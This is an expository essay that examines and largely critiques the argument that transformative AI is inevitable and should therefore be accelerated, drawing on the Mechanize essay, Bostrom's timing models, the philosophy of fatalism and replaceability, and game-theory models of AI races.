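# The argument that AI is inevitable and should therefore be accelerated

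## The argument from inevitability to acceleration

The inevitability argument is that transformative artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive whatever anyone chooses, so people should build it faster, or build it first. Transformative AI means AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, credit the first published form of the prediction to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, a point past which accelerating machines would transform human life beyond recognition. Vinge was more certain that this would happen than about how. Ten years later Vinge gave a social reason to expect it, arguing that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to have them first.

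### The Mechanize essay

The plainest recent example comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) start from their company's choice between building agents that take over entire jobs and building tools that help people do them. They call this a false choice, arguing that somebody will build the agents because agents will be more useful, so a company can only hasten the change or leave others to begin it.

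Their case starts with technology in general. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses, and these dependencies form a "tech tree" that nobody designed. They point out that inventors working apart often create the same device at about the same time, and that societies with no contact have developed similar tools and institutions. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that humanity will therefore develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and a ban to a barrier that temporarily holds back the water.

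They then answer the objection that people have turned technologies down. They reply that a society can easily restrain a technology that has cheap substitutes, as nuclear power has in coal and gas, but cannot forgo one that brings "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Human cloning, they argue, would take decades to bring benefits, so its absence so far is weak evidence against their view. In *Technocalvinism*, a section-by-section reply, Drago points out that this thesis is narrower than the one about the tree. Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, also calls the position unfalsifiable, because any technology that people leave undeveloped can be reclassified as one that did not matter enough. That criticism is only partly fair, because one can check whether a technology has a cheap substitute without waiting to see whether anyone builds the technology. But the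 cloning example shows how flexible the test is, since one can always place the benefits of an unbuilt technology further in the future.

The argument holds that AI has no substitute, that machines can in principle do any task, and that a country that declines to use them will fall behind the rest. Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to illustrate the pressure to automate. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues extend this reasoning to virtually every job and conclude that full automation is certain in the long run.

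The essay argues that automation is good only after arguing that it is inevitable. It claims that automation would bring material abundance, cures that lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain, so people should want it sooner. It closes by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a self-described technological determinist, complains that the essay argues at length for inevitability but gives desirability only about a paragraph and a half. The imbalance matters because the step from inevitability to acceleration rests entirely on the claim that automation is desirable, which has the least support.

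### The argument in numbered form

Other people use the same reasoning without the tech tree, and often without stating all of it. Its general form is this:

1. Transformative AI will arrive, whatever anyone decides.
2. If I hold back, others will build it anyway, so my restraint changes nothing.
3. It is better that I build it than that others do, or better that it comes sooner than later.
4. Therefore I should speed up.

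The "I" may be a researcher, a company or a country. Barnett and colleagues rely on the claim that sooner is better, and do not say that Mechanize would automate the economy more safely or fairly than a competitor would. Someone who fears AI can reach the same conclusion from the other half of the third premise, by arguing that worse people are close to building it too.

Much of the argument's persuasive force comes from leaving that third premise out. *The inevitability fetish*, a critical essay from the political left, separates three claims that are often merged: that AI can't be stopped, that it shouldn't be stopped, and that it should be built as fast as possible. Death is inevitable too, yet most people try to postpone it, and it would be monstrous to conclude that it should come quickly. The comparison doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, because death is bad and they think automation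 is good. But it does show that whether to hasten something inevitable depends on a separate judgement about its value.

*human agency at stake* accepts the first premise, that automation is inevitable, but reaches a different conclusion. It attributes the threat to human agency to economic inequality, which governs how people apply the machines. On that view, the debate should be about who owns and controls the machines.

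### How much the first premise claims

"AI will arrive" can mean at least three things, and they differ a great deal in how much evidence they would need.

The most modest inevitability claim is that transformative AI will come eventually, unless research stops. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general principle behind it the Technological Completion Conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will sooner or later gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". It concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than particular machines. Bostrom argues that if people neglect the direct route to a capability, they will eventually reach it by an indirect one, or general progress in instruments and understanding will make the direct route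 so easy that a tiny effort suffices.

Bostrom presented this as a conjecture and named two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or people might never develop a technology that they could, even while the rest of science continues. A permanent and successful ban on one kind of AI would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture against such a ban is assuming what they need to show.

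Even if the conjecture is true, it leaves a lot open. Research funding can bring one capability forward and leave another for later, and a capability can exist without being used. Bostrom explicitly said that one can see technology as a key influence on history without accepting any strong determinism, and allowed that if history were rerun, the industrial revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reads the conjecture as denying path dependence (the idea that early choices lock in later ones) only over the very long run. One of Sandberg's examples is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which Babbage envisioned in the 1820s and engineers had mostly built by 1991, so a technology that is developed eventually may take well over a century.

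Sandberg draws the opposite conclusion from those who favor acceleration. Some possible technologies might end the world, and if the conjecture is true, somebody will one day have them. Sandberg sees this as a good reason for people to act together to stop the conjecture from coming true. The order in which technologies arrive also matters. There was no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines, and the reverse order would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

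A much stronger claim is that the date is fixed too, so that transformative AI will arrive at about the same time whatever anyone does. *On Inevitability* (2026) offers a useful notation for such claims. Almost anything is inevitable if there is no time limit, so a speaker should say "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone who thinks human-level AI is bound to arrive within five years thinks it is 5-inevitable. The post rejects such dated claims about AI because advancing the frontier takes hundreds of billions of dollars and a small group of specialists who keep moving between the same few companies. Work that depends on so few participants is easier to interrupt than work anyone can do at home. This objection is strongest when n is small, and it would weaken if the cost of building such systems fell far enough.

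An intermediate claim is that no single actor can change when AI arrives, though many acting together might. A researcher who resigns or a company that closes may not delay it at all if rivals hire the staff and buy the computers.

Barnett and colleagues assert the modest claim and concede the point about delay. They write that bans "will only delay the inevitable", and later allow that delaying or regulating the use of a technology may be possible. Their list of what is fixed covers which technologies people develop, in what order and in what way, but not when. They come closer to claiming a fixed date when they estimate that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But this shows only how fast a company used the computing power once it existed, not that the chips and the money had to be there by 2020. Drago argues that they did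 not, citing Google's decision to publish the design on which current language models rest and the donors who founded OpenAI without expecting a return. Drago thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can rerun history to check that figure, but even a much smaller one would mean that the date depends on what people do.

The essay's advice to accelerate AI also requires that the date of AI's arrival can change. Drago finds it ironic that a company should recruit people to bring about something it calls predestined. The recruiting is less ironic on the most careful reading of the essay, which is that AI's arrival is certain but its date is not. The case for acceleration then depends on whether an earlier date is better than a later one.

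### What people use the argument for

Some people who think AI is inevitable conclude that everything should be sped up. Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement known as e/acc, holds that human-level AI follows from the second law of thermodynamics and that markets and technology together drive it on. *Human-level AI is Not Inevitable. We Have the Power to Change Course*, a newsletter post introducing an essay in the *Guardian*, quotes the line "This engine cannot be stopped" from the movement's manifesto. This version of the argument does not depend on who builds AI. Mechanize makes a similar argument based on economics instead of physics.

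Inevitability is also used to argue for building AI first, on the grounds that the other builders would be worse. The *Guardian* essay describes this as ordinary reasoning inside AI companies, where people say that if they don't build it, someone less responsible will. *On Inevitability* attributes the same reasoning to national-security officials, with China as the rival. This version can persuade people who would much prefer that nobody built the technology, an audience e/acc cannot reach. It depends on a comparison between builders, usually made by one of them. Essays by heads of AI companies often assume that AI is inevitable without arguing for it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that they present advanced AI as a destination towards which humanity was already travelling.

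The argument is also used to oppose regulation. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach found that industry witnesses used this reasoning to argue that laws to limit the spread of AI were neither possible nor desirable. Senators took up the theme. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause that some experts had requested, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush with hardly any law officers. Leach treats this as belief in technological inevitability, but it could equally be a forecast about politics, and a shortage of law officers is a reason for legislators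 to provide more enforcement. Leach selected representative passages and did not count how often the theme came up, so the study shows that people made the argument in Congress but not how much influence it had there.

Leach observes that the industry described AI both as unstoppable and as so fragile that anything beyond light rules might stall it. Both can be true only if rules slow American companies while foreign ones carry on, and that claim needs its own evidence.

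### Four ideas that the argument runs together

Fatalism is the view that choice is pointless because an outcome will come about whatever anyone chooses. For example, a fatalistic patient might refuse medicine, reasoning that "if I am going to recover, I will recover". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* distinguishes this everyday attitude of resignation from the philosophers' doctrine that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. In one of its examples, someone says in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum will win the next year's Grand National. The prediction is correct, but nobody supposes that the victory was already inevitable when the person spoke. Similarly, a forecast that transformative AI will arrive may turn out correct even though people could have prevented its arrival.

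Technological determinism, in the strong form that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes, holds that technology follows its own internal logic and dictates how society changes. One example is the belief that once the car existed, cities had to be rebuilt around it. Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* treats this as a case that looks inevitable only in hindsight. Determinists need not be fatalists, since they can accept that choices cause events but hold that physics and competition push those choices in one direction. Barnett and colleagues believe roughly this. The usual objection, which *Why do we need social singularity?* also makes, is that this view understates what institutions and organised groups can do.

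Replaceability is the claim that if one person, company or country declines to do something, another will do it instead. For example, if a shopkeeper stops selling cigarettes, customers might buy them from the shop next door and smoke as much as before. The claim does not depend on a theory of history. Whether it holds in a given town depends on whether there is a shop next door and what it charges.

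A collective-action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If one person at a concert stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing, less comfortable and with the same view as before. Staying on their feet is rational for each of them, because anyone who sat down alone would lose the view.

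### Inevitable, or impossible to stop alone

The *Fatalism* entry calls an event inevitable at a given date if nothing can then prevent it, which implies that no one then has the power to. But "no one" can mean no person acting alone, or no group of people even acting together. When a concert audience is standing, no single person can restore the seated view by sitting down, but the whole audience can. The replaceability premise, even where it is true, supports only the claim about people acting alone. It gives no reason to think that joint restraint would also change nothing.

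In *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, Amy, a newcomer to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, asked why people could not simply decide not to build such systems. Several replies agreed that this was possible in principle but saw practical obstacles. One commenter wrote that getting everyone to agree, and to keep the agreement in private, looked intractably hard. Another called it a "devilishly difficult coordination problem", because the money to be made means that everyone capable of building the technology has to hold back, not just most of them. A third did not expect governments to enforce a ban in time, while a fourth was confident that political coordination could avert catastrophe. These comments don't settle the odds, but the commenters are disagreeing about how difficult an agreement would be, and evidence can help answer that question. Calling AI inevitable assumes the answer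 without considering the evidence.

The same distinction divided people in the industry's public quarrel of autumn 2026. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported that when three rival company heads called for a slowdown in September, the former White House adviser David Sacks answered that laboratories wanting to slow down were free to do so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, maintained that a joint slowdown needed at least a waiver from competition law. Sacks was treating the pace as each company's own choice, while Amodei was treating it as a collective-action problem. *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who reported a feeling of helplessness among people who create AI. She said some of them want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own, which suggests that they don't consider AI's development inevitable.

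A collective-action problem may never be solved, and the outcome is then the same as if it had been inevitable. But unlike a sunrise, that outcome can depend on what people expect. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI itself creates pressure to move first, and *The inevitability fetish* adds that companies need investors to share the belief in order to pay for the computers. To the extent that each company races because it expects the others to race, the forecast helps bring about what it predicts. An agreement could then change the outcome by changing what each company expects, provided that each could check that the others were keeping it.

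## Whether speeding up follows if arrival is certain

Even if the first premise is true and transformative AI is certain to arrive, speeding it up could be a mistake. Philosophers have argued about inferences of this kind since antiquity, usually using the example of a sick patient.

### The lazy argument

Cicero's *On Fate*, which the website Logic Museum reproduces with an English translation, describes an argument that there is no point in calling a doctor when you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call one, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't recover either way. One of these must be your fate, so calling a doctor is pointless. Cicero explains that philosophers called this the lazy argument because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all. The argument can also be made without mentioning fate, by starting from the claim that "you will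 recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

Cicero also reports the reply of Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC who believed that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus accepted that some events are fated on their own, such as Socrates dying on a certain day, but held that others are fated only together with other events. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it is wrong to say he will wrestle with or without an opponent, because nobody can wrestle alone. Likewise, if a patient will recover because of a doctor's care, calling the doctor is as fated as the recovery.

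The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this reply "seems exactly right", but allows that fatalism may threaten deliberation in some other way. The ancient sceptic Carneades thought the lazy argument was carelessly constructed. He argued against fate instead on the grounds that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power, but something plainly is. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the lazy argument as a real problem for the Stoics. None of this helps an accelerationist, because advice to speed up AI is pointless unless people can act on it.

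In *Bringing About the Past*, Dummett (1964) describes a revival of the lazy argument in wartime London. When the siren sounded, a fatalist would reason that a bomb was either going to kill you or it wasn't, so taking shelter was either useless or unnecessary. Dummett replies by supposing that you will survive the raid. Then "if you stay in bed, you will survive" is true in a thin sense, simply because you will survive. But it can also be true that staying in bed would kill you, and that you will survive because you are about to go to the shelter. On that thin reading of "if", both statements about staying in bed are true as long as you do go. A correct prediction of survival therefore doesn't show that the shelter is useless.

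"AI will come whatever we do" contains the same error if "we" means everybody. AI needs people to design chips, write code and pay for both, just as Milo needs an opponent. If AI is certain to arrive, it is because those people are certain to do the work. Barnett and colleagues can accept this, since they think competition will reliably lead people to choose to build AI, but they can't then treat those choices as irrelevant to the outcome. If "we" means one researcher or one company, the sentence may well be true, but it is then a claim that others would do the work instead, which needs evidence.

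Strict fatalism would also make acceleration pointless, since an engineer who joined Mechanize could not bring a fated date any closer. Delay may be harder than acceleration, because a single company can add effort by itself, while slowing down may take many companies. But that practical difference doesn't follow from the certainty of AI's arrival.

### When someone else would do it

Bernard Williams gave the standard case of replaceability in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

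Judged by results, George should accept the post, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. But the world benefits only if he works less zealously than the other chemist would. The argument therefore gives George a reason to take the post and work slowly, which is nearly the opposite of acceleration. An AI company that enters the field because its rivals are reckless is in a worse position than George, because it has to keep pace with them to have any influence, whereas he can apparently work slowly and keep his job.

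Williams doubted that accepting the job could be right. He held that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what others do when we fail to prevent it. He thought that telling George his convictions must give way whenever a keener chemist is available cuts him off from the commitments that make his life his own. This will not persuade people who judge acts only by their results, but it explains why many people would feel that George had done wrong even if every prediction about the other chemist were correct.

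Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His examples included a weapons scientist like George and Britain's sale of arms to South Africa. Glover gave more weight to consequences than Williams did, but warned that people who use the excuse often leave some of them out, such as how a refusal influences other people. He also discussed the related excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anybody, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, a contribution to it counts even if it is too small to notice.

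Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), showed that being replaceable sometimes changes what a person should do. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise them to safety. You could be the fourth, but a fifth person is ready to step in, and you could go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If you credit yourself with saving twenty-five of the miners, you will stay, and the ten will die. You should go, because the fifth person can take your place and the miners will still be saved.

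Parfit then described a case in which the same reasoning goes wrong. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act that makes no difference on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The relevant set is the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which here means both shooters. For AI, the group might be a handful of companies, each correctly observing that the others would carry on without it.

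Judged by results alone, "someone else will do it" is a good excuse when the replacement is practically certain and would do the same thing just as soon and no better. Taking part must also not add to the total effort, a condition that often fails in a growing industry. If George takes the weapons research post, the keener chemist may find another laboratory, and the field then has two researchers instead of one. The excuse is also much weaker when the potential replacements could agree to hold back together. Psychologists have tested how readily people adopt the excuse, but those tests don't show whether it is sound.

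The excuse that the work would have happened anyway also undermines any claim to credit for speeding it up. A company's effect is the difference between what happens if it builds a system and what happens if it doesn't. If a rival would release the same system on the same day, the company changes nothing by holding back or by building, so it isn't bringing any cures forward. It therefore can't claim, about the same system, both that the work would have happened anyway and that its work is saving lives by coming sooner.

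### A replacement who is late, or who may not come

Most real replacements are neither certain nor immediate. Suppose a company could release a harmful system today that would kill ten people a month for the next five years, or 600 in all. If the company declines, there is an 80% chance that a rival releases the same system six months later and a 20% chance that nobody does within the five years.

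If the rival appears, it causes 54 months of harm, or 540 deaths. The expected number of deaths if the company declines is therefore 0.8 × 540 = 432, so declining saves 168 lives on average. Someone told only that a replacement was "very likely" might have guessed that declining would save almost no one. The six-month delay accounts for 48 of the 168 lives. The other 120 come from the one-in-five chance that no rival appears, which people tend to ignore when they round "probably" up to "certainly".

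A more harmful replacement can reverse the result. If the rival's version would kill 15 people a month and the company declines, the expected deaths are 0.8 × 54 × 15 = 648, which is 48 more than if the company had gone ahead. The two choices lead to equal expected deaths when the rival is about 39% more harmful than the company. George would likewise need to know roughly how much worse the other chemist is, and his only evidence is what his colleague has told him.

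The probability of 0.8 also depends on what other people decide. Suppose it reflects four rivals, each with an independent chance of about 33% of stepping in. If some of them hold back too, the figures change quickly:

| Who holds back | Chance that someone else steps in | Expected delay within the five years |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 80% | 17 months |
| The company and two rivals | 55% | 30 months |
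| The company and all four rivals | 0% | 60 months |

Real rivals watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and game theory is better suited to studying how they respond. But even this simple version shows that a company's replaceability depends on what the others have agreed to. The first company was highly replaceable only because the others had not agreed to anything.

The same arithmetic favors speed if the system is beneficial. If it saved ten lives a month instead of ending them, declining would lead to 168 more deaths. The case for acceleration therefore depends on the claim that earlier arrival is good, which people have defended in three main ways.

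### Lives that earlier medicine would save

The Mechanize essay mentions medical cures only briefly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the most developed case for speed on those grounds. About 170,000 people die every day, so each month of delay in a technology that could prevent most of those deaths would mean up to five million more deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering an operation that might be fatal, but who will die of severe heart disease without it.

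The simplest calculation assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, it keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability of failure. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is this high largely because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be one in three.

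That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A starting risk of 50% then justifies waiting a little over nine years, 20% justifies about eight months, and 5% justifies no wait at all.

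At that rate of progress, the formula always puts the right moment at the point where the risk has fallen to about 19%, wherever it started. Below that level, waiting another year loses more expected life to ordinary deaths than the year's research saves. A nearly one-in-five chance of killing everyone is an extraordinary risk to accept, and the model allows it because it counts only the years that people now alive stand to gain or lose.

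Bostrom acknowledges that restriction and left the interests of future generations, which could completely change the answer, for later work. In 2003 Bostrom had argued that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighed the dangers of waiting against those of launching, and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept risks of a few percent, which is far below 97%. Binder also found that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept larger risks, which is a reason for caution about letting the people who expect to gain most choose the date.

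Critics raised other objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. People want their children to live well and the world to continue, he said, and counting healthy life-years misses most of that. Bostrom replied that the paper does discuss concern for one's children, and that he would not endorse its narrow moral view all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible one. Another commenter pointed out that the models leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines.

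Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient because the expected life-years are favorable commits a serious wrong, so the objection applies even if Bostrom's numbers are right. It applies less clearly to waiting, though waiting also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, particularly the old and the ill. Bostrom notes that they have the most to gain from an early launch.

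Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it could make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years. One LessWrong commenter complained that the paper treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The omission matters for acceleration because specialized AI might help develop such treatments. Someone who wants to save lives could then favor faster medical AI and slower general AI.

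Even on its own terms, Bostrom's analysis only partly supports accelerationists. In his more detailed models, safety research goes fastest just after a fully capable system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a company that pauses alone can wait only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. A longer pause would need government action or an agreement among rivals. Anyone who thinks restraint is impossible therefore can't rely on this plan, because without the pause, hurrying reduces the time for research and doesn't improve safety.

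Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire, from bad regulation to a temporary halt that becomes permanent, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Chips that pile up

The overhang argument is a reason to go faster that even some people who fear AI have found convincing. If companies stop training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, unused capability builds up, which is the overhang. When training resumes, AI improves suddenly, and society gets no practice with the intermediate systems. Proponents conclude that steady progress now would be safer than a jump later. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less of an overhang.

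The argument is right that a sudden jump in capability has a drawback, because people found many faults in earlier models only after millions of users had tried them, and a jump would skip that stage. In the worst case on Bostrom's list, a pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, and nobody could then govern its use.

A sudden jump after a pause need not mean that AI arrives earlier. Suppose that, without a pause, the computing power behind the largest models would grow fourfold every year, reaching 16 times today's level after two years. If companies instead stop for two years while chips and money accumulate at full speed, then spend everything at once, they jump straight to 16 times. That is more abrupt, but it gets them no further than they would have been anyway, and the world has had two more years to prepare. If accumulation slows during the pause, they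 end up somewhere below 16 times. The pause makes things worse only if those two years of preparation are worth less than two years of experience with the systems that companies would have built. That could be the case, particularly if safety researchers learn little from older models.

The overhang, meaning the computing power that would build up during a pause in training, depends on the kind of pause. Companies buy chips largely because they expect to train and run more capable models, so they would order fewer if investors believed the pause would hold. Some orders would continue because existing models also need chips to serve their users. Limiting chips as well as training would shrink the overhang further, and a rule that training may grow only gradually after the pause would spread out the jump in capabilities.

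The argument is also odd coming from a company that is raising money to buy more chips. Acceleration reduces an overhang if it puts existing hardware to use sooner, but if it pays for new factories and data centers, it adds to the world's hardware, including what is available to the next developer with a better algorithm.

### Getting there before worse people

The third argument for speed is George's, applied to companies and countries. If a careless or malicious group is close to building transformative AI, a careful group may reduce the total danger by arriving first, even if it must take some risks to do so. Suppose the careful group would cause a catastrophe with probability 10% and the careless one with probability 30%, and the careful group has a 40% chance of arriving first at its present pace. The overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. If hurrying raises the careful group's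 own risk to 15% but its chance of arriving first to 70%, the overall risk falls to 19.5%, so on these numbers it should hurry.

This is a real possibility, and Bostrom's list includes the reverse case, in which a pause only moves the work to less scrupulous developers. But the margin in the example is small. If hurrying raised the careful group's risk to 20%, the total would be 23% and the advice would reverse. A rival that cut corners in response could have the same effect. Nobody can measure these probabilities to within five percentage points.

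The people who estimate how dangerous a rival would be are usually the ones who want to hurry. Two rivals may each sincerely believe that the other is more careless, and they can't both be right. An outsider applying the argument would ask for evidence that one is more dangerous, such as a history of ignoring its own safety tests, and wouldn't count the rivalry itself.

Even a sound version of the argument supports being ahead of particular people, which is different from having AI arrive sooner. A careful group that is already two years ahead gains little protection by moving faster, and could use some of that time for safety work. If the lead is only two months, slowing the rival down or reaching an agreement that both sides can verify would work as well as speeding up. The argument favors acceleration only when those alternatives are unavailable, so it depends on the same doubt about coordination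 that supports the replaceability premise.

### Humanity as a single agent

Replying to the Mechanize essay, Kulveit objected that its determinism leaves out agency, and in particular the possibility that humanity's capacity to act as a whole could change. He conceded that humanity is not well coordinated today. But he saw a trend towards more deliberate collective action, and argued that a civilization able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop, and in what order. On this view, Barnett and colleagues have described how technology develops when nobody directs it and have mistaken that for a permanent law.

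The objection exposes a gap in the argument's historical evidence. Independent inventions show what happens without coordination, since people who have never heard of each other can't agree to hold back. They are weak evidence of what people could do if they had the means to make agreements and check that they were kept.

A weakness of this argument is that the capacity for joint action will arrive too late to matter if it takes a century or more to mature and transformative AI takes a decade or two. Kulveit's trend is also disputable, because states and companies can get better at pursuing their own aims without getting better at pursuing shared ones. However, limiting the most expensive training runs might require only the cooperation of the few companies and governments able to pay for them, rather than a unified civilization, for as long as such runs stay expensive.

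Kulveit described a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that takes power away from humans. If that is right, acceleration shortens the time in which humanity could become able to choose, and so helps make the claim that nobody can choose come true. This effect is missing from all the arguments for speed. An accelerationist could answer that advanced AI would itself help people coordinate, and Bostrom lists help with avoiding war among its possible benefits, but that help would come after the decision about how fast to build it.

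## Game-theory models of AI races

People who say that nobody can risk holding back usually mean that racing is each side's best choice whatever the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to check when that is true. A model lists the players, their options and their payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. If no player could do better by changing only their own choice, the choices form an equilibrium, which can last even when everybody dislikes it.

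In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by betraying the other, so both do, and they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In an assurance game, each side does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone, so each waits for the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same.

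The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game can both end in a race, but the remedies differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so the promise is worthless without enforcement. In an assurance game, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it believes the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race between countries for superintelligence is an assurance game, which it calls a "trust dilemma", rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

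### Three games with different risks

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compared three simple games to show how much depends on the danger. Two players each own ten units of wealth, and building a weapon costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten. If both build, neither can take anything, and each has merely paid the cost. Grace then added a risk that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose their ten units whoever built. Calling that probability *p*, these are the payoffs to "you", and the game looks the same from the rival's side:

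| You | Your rival | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | Any *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 | 9 − 20*p* |
| Hold back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 | −1 − 10*p* |

If building carries no risk, you do better by building whatever your rival does. You gain 9 instead of 0 if your rival holds back, and lose 1 instead of 10 if your rival builds. The same is true for your rival, so you both build and each lose 1, even though you would both lose nothing by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Grace regards as the standard picture of an arms race.

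If building is certain to destroy everything, your best choice is to hold back even if your rival builds, since building would only add its cost to your losses. If the chance of destruction is 50%, the race is an assurance game, and your best choice is to do whatever your rival does. Building alone has an expected payoff of −1, because the equal chances of gaining and losing ten units cancel out and leave only the cost of building. If your rival builds, you lose 6 on average by joining in and 10 by holding back.

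Grace concluded that it is far from obvious that AI developers are in an arms race. She later argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly".

### Where racing stops being the best choice

Grace worked out only these three cases. Her payoffs also determine where one game turns into another, though she didn't publish that calculation. If your rival holds back, building is worthwhile when 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, so when *p* is below 0.45. If your rival builds, joining in is worthwhile when −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, so when *p* is below 0.9. That gives three ranges:

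| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 45% to 90% | Do what the rival does | Assurance game |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the rival does | No reason to race |

Above 90%, an accurate view of the danger would be enough, and nobody would need a treaty. Grace compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without any agreement because hardly anyone wants to do it.

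The upper boundary is so high because the model assumes that one builder creates the whole risk, which favors racing. Once one player has built, the other is no safer for holding back, so it may as well build too unless survival is too unlikely to justify the cost. If each builder instead added a separate risk of *p*, the upper boundary would fall from 90% to about 68%, and a player facing a reckless rival would have more reason to stay out.

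### How the expectation of a race creates one

In the middle range, the best choice depends on how likely you think your rival is to build. Call that probability *q*. Building has an expected payoff of *q*(−1 − 10*p*) + (1 − *q*)(9 − 20*p*), and holding back has one of −10*q*. Building is better when

*q* > 2 − 0.9/*p*

At *p* = 0.5, the threshold is 20%. It rises to 50% when *p* is 0.6 and to 80% when *p* is 0.75.

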